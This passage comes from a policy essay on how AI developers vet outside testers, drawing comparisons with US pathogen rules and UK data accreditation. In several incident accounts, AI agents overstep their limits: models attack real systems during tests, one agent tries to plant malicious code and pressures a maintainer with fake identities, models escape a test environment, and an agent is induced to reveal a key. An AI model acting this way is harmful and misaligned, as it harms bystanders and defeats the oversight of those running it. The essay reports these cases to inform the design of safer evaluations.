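In the example, the 8,910 honest people with access pose no risk. In practice, approved people share their access, have it stolen and make mistakes. A good record can also mislead. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the payments would look like evidence of honest work. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer, posed as an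 equipment maker in the American defence industry.

#### Leaks and theft

A small group on Discord, a chat service, reportedly got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model and limited it to about 40 organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluations for Anthropic, and showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was hosted, using information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company.

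Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking, but the vetting did nothing to ensure that. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak had been nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. Vetting 40 organisations does not mean vetting everyone who works for them. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

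Outsiders can also steal an organisation's access without anyone inside betraying it. METR (2026), one of the best-known independent evaluators, disclosed that an attacker stole one of its API keys in March. A researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the key, then used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of credits and the developer had provided the credits for free.

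The key worked only on public models, because METR keeps access to unreleased models and models without safeguards behind stricter barriers. In May, hackers who may have been looking for such access probed METR's systems. At around the same time, METR, itself a vetted organisation, had accidentally put some sensitive output from restricted models in a database that a flaw left open to outsiders. METR believes the hackers did not get this output. An independent security researcher with no special access found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty.

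#### Accidents in approved tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is about as well vetted as a tester can be. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on mock networks. It gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters on hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted partner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

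Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026)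 reports that Anthropic judged its model's conduct severe.

Background checks on AISI's staff would not have prevented the accident. Approval made it more likely, because it gave AISI versions of the models with fewer filters than the public versions.

A similar problem affected Irregular, a company that developers hire to test models' hacking skills before release. Irregular had invented a company for a test without realising that its name matched a real website. In a handful of runs, models with unintended internet access attacked the real site, and some reached its production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts such failures at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It adds that testers usually have only 48 to 72 hours per round, which leaves little time to check the setup.

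According to ComplexDiscovery, test environments in incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, and in another involving OpenAI, came from Irregular. When developers rely on the same few approved testers, one mistake can affect several developers and be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three in July. It found a fourth only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

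### Whom vetting shuts out

The companies' published rules bar some people from applying. OpenAI's research credits, for example, require an affiliation, and the upper tiers of both companies' cybersecurity schemes admit only organisations. These rules probably exclude some capable testers, but nobody has counted how many, and any estimate of the safety failures missed as a result would be a guess.

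An average acceptance rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,900 honest applicants in the earlier example belong to an institution and the other 900 don't. If the company admits 97% of the first group and 20% of the second, it still admits 90% overall. But it turns away 720 people without an institution and only 270 with one. People without an institution make up 9% of the honest applicants but 73% of those wrongly refused.

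People in poorer countries face obstacles that have little to do with whether they are trustworthy. A paid subscription and a physical security key presumably cost a student in Nairobi a much larger share of their income than one in New York, and a small firm may be unable to get the accreditations that a vetting team recognises. A company that excludes such people might miss failures like one found in Singapore's tests, where an application withstood an English speaker's attempts for an hour but revealed its data at once in Khmer. The tests don't show that vetting has caused any company to miss such a failure.

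Nationality rules have had a clearer effect. The June 2026 controls cut off foreign users regardless of their record, though no safety study is known to have stopped as a result. Hurel and colleagues say that strict access limits have constrained where and how independent researchers can test, and quote a warning that such policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". They do not measure how much research has been lost.

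Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which is the best figure on wrongful exclusion. It shows that a large company wrongly bans many users, but not whether it wrongly bans some groups more often than others.

### Can companies choose friendly testers?

A company that picks its own testers can turn down people who might embarrass it without anyone outside knowing. The 2024 safe-harbour paper reported researchers' impression that contacts help people get into OpenAI's access programme. That impression should be taken seriously, but it doesn't measure the effect of contacts, and people with good contacts may also have better research records.

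Companies can influence approved testers in less obvious ways too. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it relied on drafts and other private material from the company. METR (2025) says that both the assessment and the review went through several revisions as a result, though METR's questions may simply have improved Anthropic's work. METR also showed its 2026 account of the security incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after their feedback.

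But METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Anthropic was still preparing transcripts for METR in August, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

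This is good evidence that an approved evaluator can be blunt and keep its access. It is weaker evidence about unknown critics, because journalists would ask why if Anthropic dropped METR, but a rejected student who had written a hostile paper might never learn the reason.

Anthropic left AISI out of its early tests of Mythos 5.1 about five weeks after the July incident. OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved, still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that Anthropic's decision was linked to the incident, but it could have had an unrelated reason, such as pressure from the US government.

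Concern for its reputation can quickly restrain a company when outsiders can see what it has done. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release, Anthropic backed down over the model's hidden limits on AI research when researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". A rejected application attracts much less attention, especially if the company gives no reason.

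Outside rules help somewhat, but a company that has to hire an auditor can still look for a lenient one. Only a few schemes, such as the EU's system for platform data, let someone other than the company choose the researcher.

Companies could check whether they favour friendly testers by comparing how often they accept critics and other applicants with similar records. They have the applications, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

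## What would a fair vetting scheme require?

Acceptance rates might reveal that a vetting scheme is unfair, but they wouldn't show how to fix it. Anyone who designs a scheme for AI testers has to decide:

- whether to approve people, institutions, projects or a way of behaving
- who makes the decision
- what evidence to accept
- how much stricter the checks should be for more dangerous tests
- how long approval lasts
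- how people can appeal against a refusal
- who controls what testers publish

Other fields have years of experience with these choices. The United States vets people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, and Britain vets researchers who use confidential government data.

### Background checks for pathogen researchers

American laboratories need permission to hold "select agents", which are officially listed dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium. Anyone who could get hold of one also needs individual approval. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the laboratory's "responsible official" must start the application, and the person then fills in a form and provides fingerprints. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration and national-security databases.

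They look mainly for "restricted persons", whom the law bars from access. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the grounds, which include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. The law also bars nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Other foreigners can qualify, but only while they are in the country legally. These restrictions are much narrower than those in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which excluded every foreign national.

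Approval lasts up to three years, and officials can cancel it at any time. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must keep monitoring their staff and give them a way to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests periodic checks of criminal records and visas.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 active approvals and denied access to 18 people. If about a third of the approvals came up for a decision that year, officials refused roughly 0.6% of applicants. Laboratories had probably already turned away most people who would have failed.

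A fixed list of grounds lets applicants work out beforehand whether they are likely to pass, and it leaves officials little room to punish a critic. But it is crude, because an old fraud conviction counts against a careful scientist and someone with bad intentions can pass if their record is clean. People without a laboratory can't apply.

The comparison between pathogens and AI works best for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which only a few organisations hold. It fails for public chatbots. People who handle pathogens are checked before they get access, but millions of people can already try to jailbreak a public chatbot, so fingerprinting only the researchers who plan to publish would not protect anyone.

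### The Five Safes for official data

Britain lets researchers study government records from which officials have removed identifying details. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* describes five conditions, known as the Five Safes:

- **Safe data:** nobody should be able to identify a person or business from the records.
- **Safe people:** each researcher has training and accreditation.
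- **Safe project:** the research is lawful, ethical and in the public interest.
- **Safe place:** researchers work inside an approved secure computer system.
- **Safe outputs:** staff check results before they leave the system.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on revised rules, reports that the scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 secure systems and nearly 1,300 projects. The organisation running the secure system checks each application against a standard tool, and the authority approves those that comply. Harder cases go to an independent panel. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) says the panel has an independent chair, a senior representative of the national statistician, at least three people from government bodies that supply data, and at least six independent senior researchers. Members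 must declare outside interests and, where appropriate, step aside. The panel publishes summaries of the applications it rejects and its reasons for rejecting them.

Under the revised rules, research can count as being in the public interest because it challenges official statistics, so a critic of the government could qualify because of the criticism. An AI scheme could usefully copy this rule to stop a company from refusing a study because it might embarrass the company.

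However, the body that owns the data can still refuse. If an AI company had the same right, a panel's approval would be little more than a recommendation.

The secure system is also harder to reproduce for AI models than for tax records, because a model may be able to break out. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Checking outputs is harder too, because the most important result may be a jailbreak prompt that anyone could reuse. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a closer parallel, in which the biological data used to train AI models is kept in secure systems and staff check that no dangerous genetic sequences or laboratory instructions leave. A researcher studying a model without safeguards could similarly be allowed to take out success rates but not the model's replies.

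### Who vouches, and who decides

If a scheme approves institutions, people who know the researchers do the vetting. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes this for AI tools that design proteins and genomes, based on the identity checks banks use against money laundering. A university would confirm a researcher's identity and purpose, and the company hosting the tool would monitor how the researcher used it. A university that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool could lose access for all its researchers.

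Universities could also sponsor researchers who have no institution, but a university would be risking its own access to help a stranger. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, because a university might refuse only because it was busy or had never heard of the person.

Choosing who vets researchers involves a similar trade-off. A company knows its model, can decide quickly and is harmed if someone leaks it, but it has a reason to exclude critics. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model's benefits for cyber defence can depend on the company's "private allocation decisions". A regulator has more authority but tends to be slow.

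Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recommend that an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, sort AI systems into three tiers and set the conditions for using each. Auditors and red teamers would have a separate class of access to the two upper tiers, so their rights wouldn't depend on being ordinary customers. Toh and Jain don't explain how someone would qualify as a red teamer, which is what an independent tester most needs to know.

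### What "vetted" should mean

NIST's draft guidance recommends support for "vetted external researchers". In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io asks developers to publish a research-access policy that defines "vetted" so that people without an institution can qualify. It notes that the state laws and NIST's guidance repeatedly favour institutions, such as accredited universities and "verified organizations".

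The British data scheme shows that a definition can be short and need not require a university post. Under its revised criteria, the UK Statistics Authority would accept either a degree with relevant training in research methods or two years' experience of applied research. Researchers would also have to complete a course, sign a declaration and appear on a public register. Someone still gaining the necessary skills could get provisional accreditation if an accredited researcher supervised them.

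For AI testers, a record of past findings would be better evidence than a degree, but such records are often incomplete. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tried to identify who had found each software flaw in the CVE list. The official record named a finder for fewer than half. Companies' thank-you notes, bounty payments and researchers' own write-ups identified some of the others, but 47,630 flaws still had no known finder. A vetting team that looked only at the CVE list would overlook many capable people. It might also miss someone who had spent years documenting bias in chatbots, because the list covers software vulnerabilities.

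*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests accepting several kinds of evidence, including publications, conference talks and membership of a relevant group. If an applicant has none of these, a reasonable explanation may be enough. Experts interviewed for the paper worried that tests of "legitimacy" favour established, wealthy institutions, particularly over newer ones in poorer countries. One expert wanted a person, rather than automatic checks, to review the evidence.

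Flexibility helps unusual applicants, but it also lets reviewers favour people they know. Publishing the reasons for refusals, as the British panel does, would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Matching the checks to the danger

Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk. At each level above the lowest, they require less from people who use the tool through an API than from people who download it, because the host can monitor API users and cut them off.

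| Risk from the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

An email address and an affiliation with a relevant group are enough to show legitimacy at the lower levels. Someone who has to give a reason might also show an identity document and evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the host might ask for funding documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

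A scheme for AI testers could use the same steps, but it should base them on the access that approval would add. An account and rules of conduct should be enough for testing a public chatbot. Someone who wants access to an unreleased version without safeguards should need a specific project.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) instead proposes matching checks to the risk of each request. Anyone could get answers to most questions, but users would have to show identification to learn a moderately risky laboratory method and would need a biosafety certificate for the riskiest topics. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The estimate comes from Claude usage data, and nobody has tested the full system.

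This system would suit a virologist who wants help with an experiment. It would be less useful to someone testing the public safeguards, who would still need an unverified account. It would also link people's names to sensitive questions, so Wybitul suggests privacy protections. Some countries may not issue the certificates it requires, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for those cases.

*BioTIER* (2026) presents a set of biology questions for testing when models refuse. It proposes that models refuse the most dangerous questions from everyone, with a rare exception for researchers checking whether developers had removed the relevant material from the training data. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get answers to less dangerous questions.

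*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving defenders better hacking tools, puts security researchers in the middle of three tiers. The top tier is for companies whose products many people depend on, such as the makers of operating systems. That ranking makes sense for distributing defensive tools, but it would be a poor way to choose people to test a model, because the maker of an operating system may know nothing about how chatbots respond to children.

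### Expiry and appeals

Approvals that last for years save everyone work, but they also leave more time for an approved researcher to change jobs or be corrupted. Britain's revised rules would accredit researchers for five years by default and require separate approval for each project. AI models change much faster than government records, so approval to test a single version might be useless by the time it arrived. A better arrangement would approve a research question for a year or two and let the researcher study it on new versions as they come out. Access to versions without safeguards could still expire after a few weeks.

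The two existing schemes differ more on appeals. An American pathogen researcher has 180 days to challenge a refusal in writing and must explain the factual basis for the appeal, but remains barred in the meantime. In Britain, applicants have 28 working days and can challenge only the procedure. If the panel followed its rules but misjudged the research, they have to submit a new application. The appeals panel also includes the chair of the panel that refused them.

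It makes sense to keep people away from anthrax while they appeal, because a mistaken approval could be disastrous. The same restriction would be excessive for someone who wants to keep an ordinary chatbot account. A fair AI scheme would let applicants appeal the decision itself to people who hadn't made it, and would set a deadline for an answer, as the 2024 safe-harbour proposal did.

Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the scheme. They would require a person to review each case before anyone is suspended, but they would let companies share lists of people and institutions they had excluded. Sharing lists would stop someone banned for misuse from moving to another provider. It would also spread mistakes, because anyone Anthropic banned and later reinstated could have lost access to other companies' models too. Companies should at least wait until any appeal is over before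 adding a name to a shared list.

### Who controls publication

A company that controls publication can prevent a dangerous leak, but it can also hide bad news. The public is more likely to hear about a failure if the researcher controls publication, though the report might include instructions for causing it.

The British data scheme handles publication and confidentiality separately. Researchers must make their results openly available within a reasonable time, while staff at the secure system remove anything that might identify someone. Any exception to the publication rule must be listed and justified on a public register. People reviewing a study before publication can also get accredited to examine its data.

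An independent checker could remove a working jailbreak or laboratory instructions from an AI study, but not its conclusions. The checker would need to understand the subject, since a detail that seems harmless might be the one an attacker lacked. Other accredited researchers could repeat the test inside the secure system.

### Objections from companies and security officials

Companies can object that a panel would be giving away access to something it doesn't own. Hurel and colleagues say evaluators need access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the technology industry, and they list theft by state-backed groups among the risks. If a panel approved a spy, the spy could steal the company's model, and the panel would lose its reputation. The company should therefore be able to set security conditions and object on specific grounds, but it doesn't need a veto over who studies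 its models. Online platforms can set such conditions and raise such objections when an EU regulator orders them to share data.

A panel would also struggle with the number of applicants. Members of the British panel review up to four applications a month by correspondence, and each application needs responses from at least four members. A panel with the minimum of ten members besides the chair can therefore review about ten applications a month. One public contest to hijack AI agents attracted almost 2,000 people. A panel could handle requests for unreleased models, but requiring everyone to apply would halt ordinary red teaming.

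*Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that managing access in tiers could slow down legitimate users and, if the tiers are unfair, lead to lawsuits.

Security officials worry instead that an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. *BioTIER* lists this among unsolved problems, along with shared credentials and forged identities. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-funded government could set up a front institution and that no system fully stops insiders. They expect their scheme mainly to deter people acting alone. These limits are strong reasons to keep monitoring people after approving them to use dangerous model versions, but they don't justify favouring a famous university over a careful independent tester.

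Vetting also fails when anyone can download the model. Feldman and colleagues want developers to stop publishing the weights of the biological tools their scheme covers, and Toh and Jain want the same for frontier models. This would keep some attackers from removing the safeguards, but it would also deprive independent researchers of the models they can study most freely.

### Three applicants

Three invented applicants show how much the design matters.

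The first is a postdoctoral virologist at an American university who wants to measure how much a model without safeguards helps with dangerous experiments. The second is an independent tester in Britain, a UK national with years of bounty payments and published findings but no employer. This tester wants to hide instructions in emails to dummy accounts and see whether AI agents follow them. The third works for a Kenyan children's charity and wants to find out whether a chatbot will advise adults on grooming children if they ask in Swahili, and whether an image generator will produce abuse images.

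Suppose each applies under three designs:

- **Company discretion** works as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic today.
- **A licensed profession** resembles Britain's draft hacking defence. A cybersecurity body licenses UK nationals who prove their competence, and companies must let them test public products.
- **An independent body** resembles the British data panel but can overrule companies, accepts foreign applicants and hears appeals against the decision itself.

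| | Company discretion | Licensed profession | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | May get credits for public models; needs an invitation for one without safeguards | Refused | Approved to work in a secure system |
| Independent tester | Can enter OpenAI's public bounty; needs Anthropic's permission to test Claude | Approved for any public product | Approved if the panel accepts the public record |
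| Charity worker | May get credits if the charity does research; needs an invitation to ask for forbidden content | Refused | Approved for the chatbot test where it is lawful; the panel can't authorise illegal images |
| What testing might miss | Failures the company would rather not look for | Failures that take knowledge of biology, child protection or Swahili to find | Failures that appear in a model's first days or fall outside the approved plan |

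When companies decide who gets access, the virologist and the charity worker depend on an invitation, and they might not learn why if none comes. The charity worker may be the least likely to get one. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) noted in June that the group vetted to use Mythos included no African organisation, and that no policy adopted in Nairobi could change that. Anthropic has since opened its programme to more applicants, but the programme still doesn't cover tests of Claude's own safeguards.

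The licence works very well for the independent tester, who can start work on the day a new model comes out, but it doesn't help the other two because it tests skill in the wrong subject. Adding licences for virologists and child-protection workers would help, but each would need its own standard, and the nationality rule would still exclude the charity worker.

The independent body admits all three for at least part of their work, but slowly. If the tester had to wait six weeks before sending emails to dummy accounts, criminals could find the same weakness first. A rule of conduct would suit this tester better and would also cover unexpected findings. The virologist has less reason to complain about the wait, because the model without safeguards could do real harm if misused.

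None of the three designs can make the charity worker's image test legal. Once Britain's regulations are in force, the charity could give its Swahili prompts to an authorised tester there, perhaps the Internet Watch Foundation. The tester could then run them if the developer gave it access.
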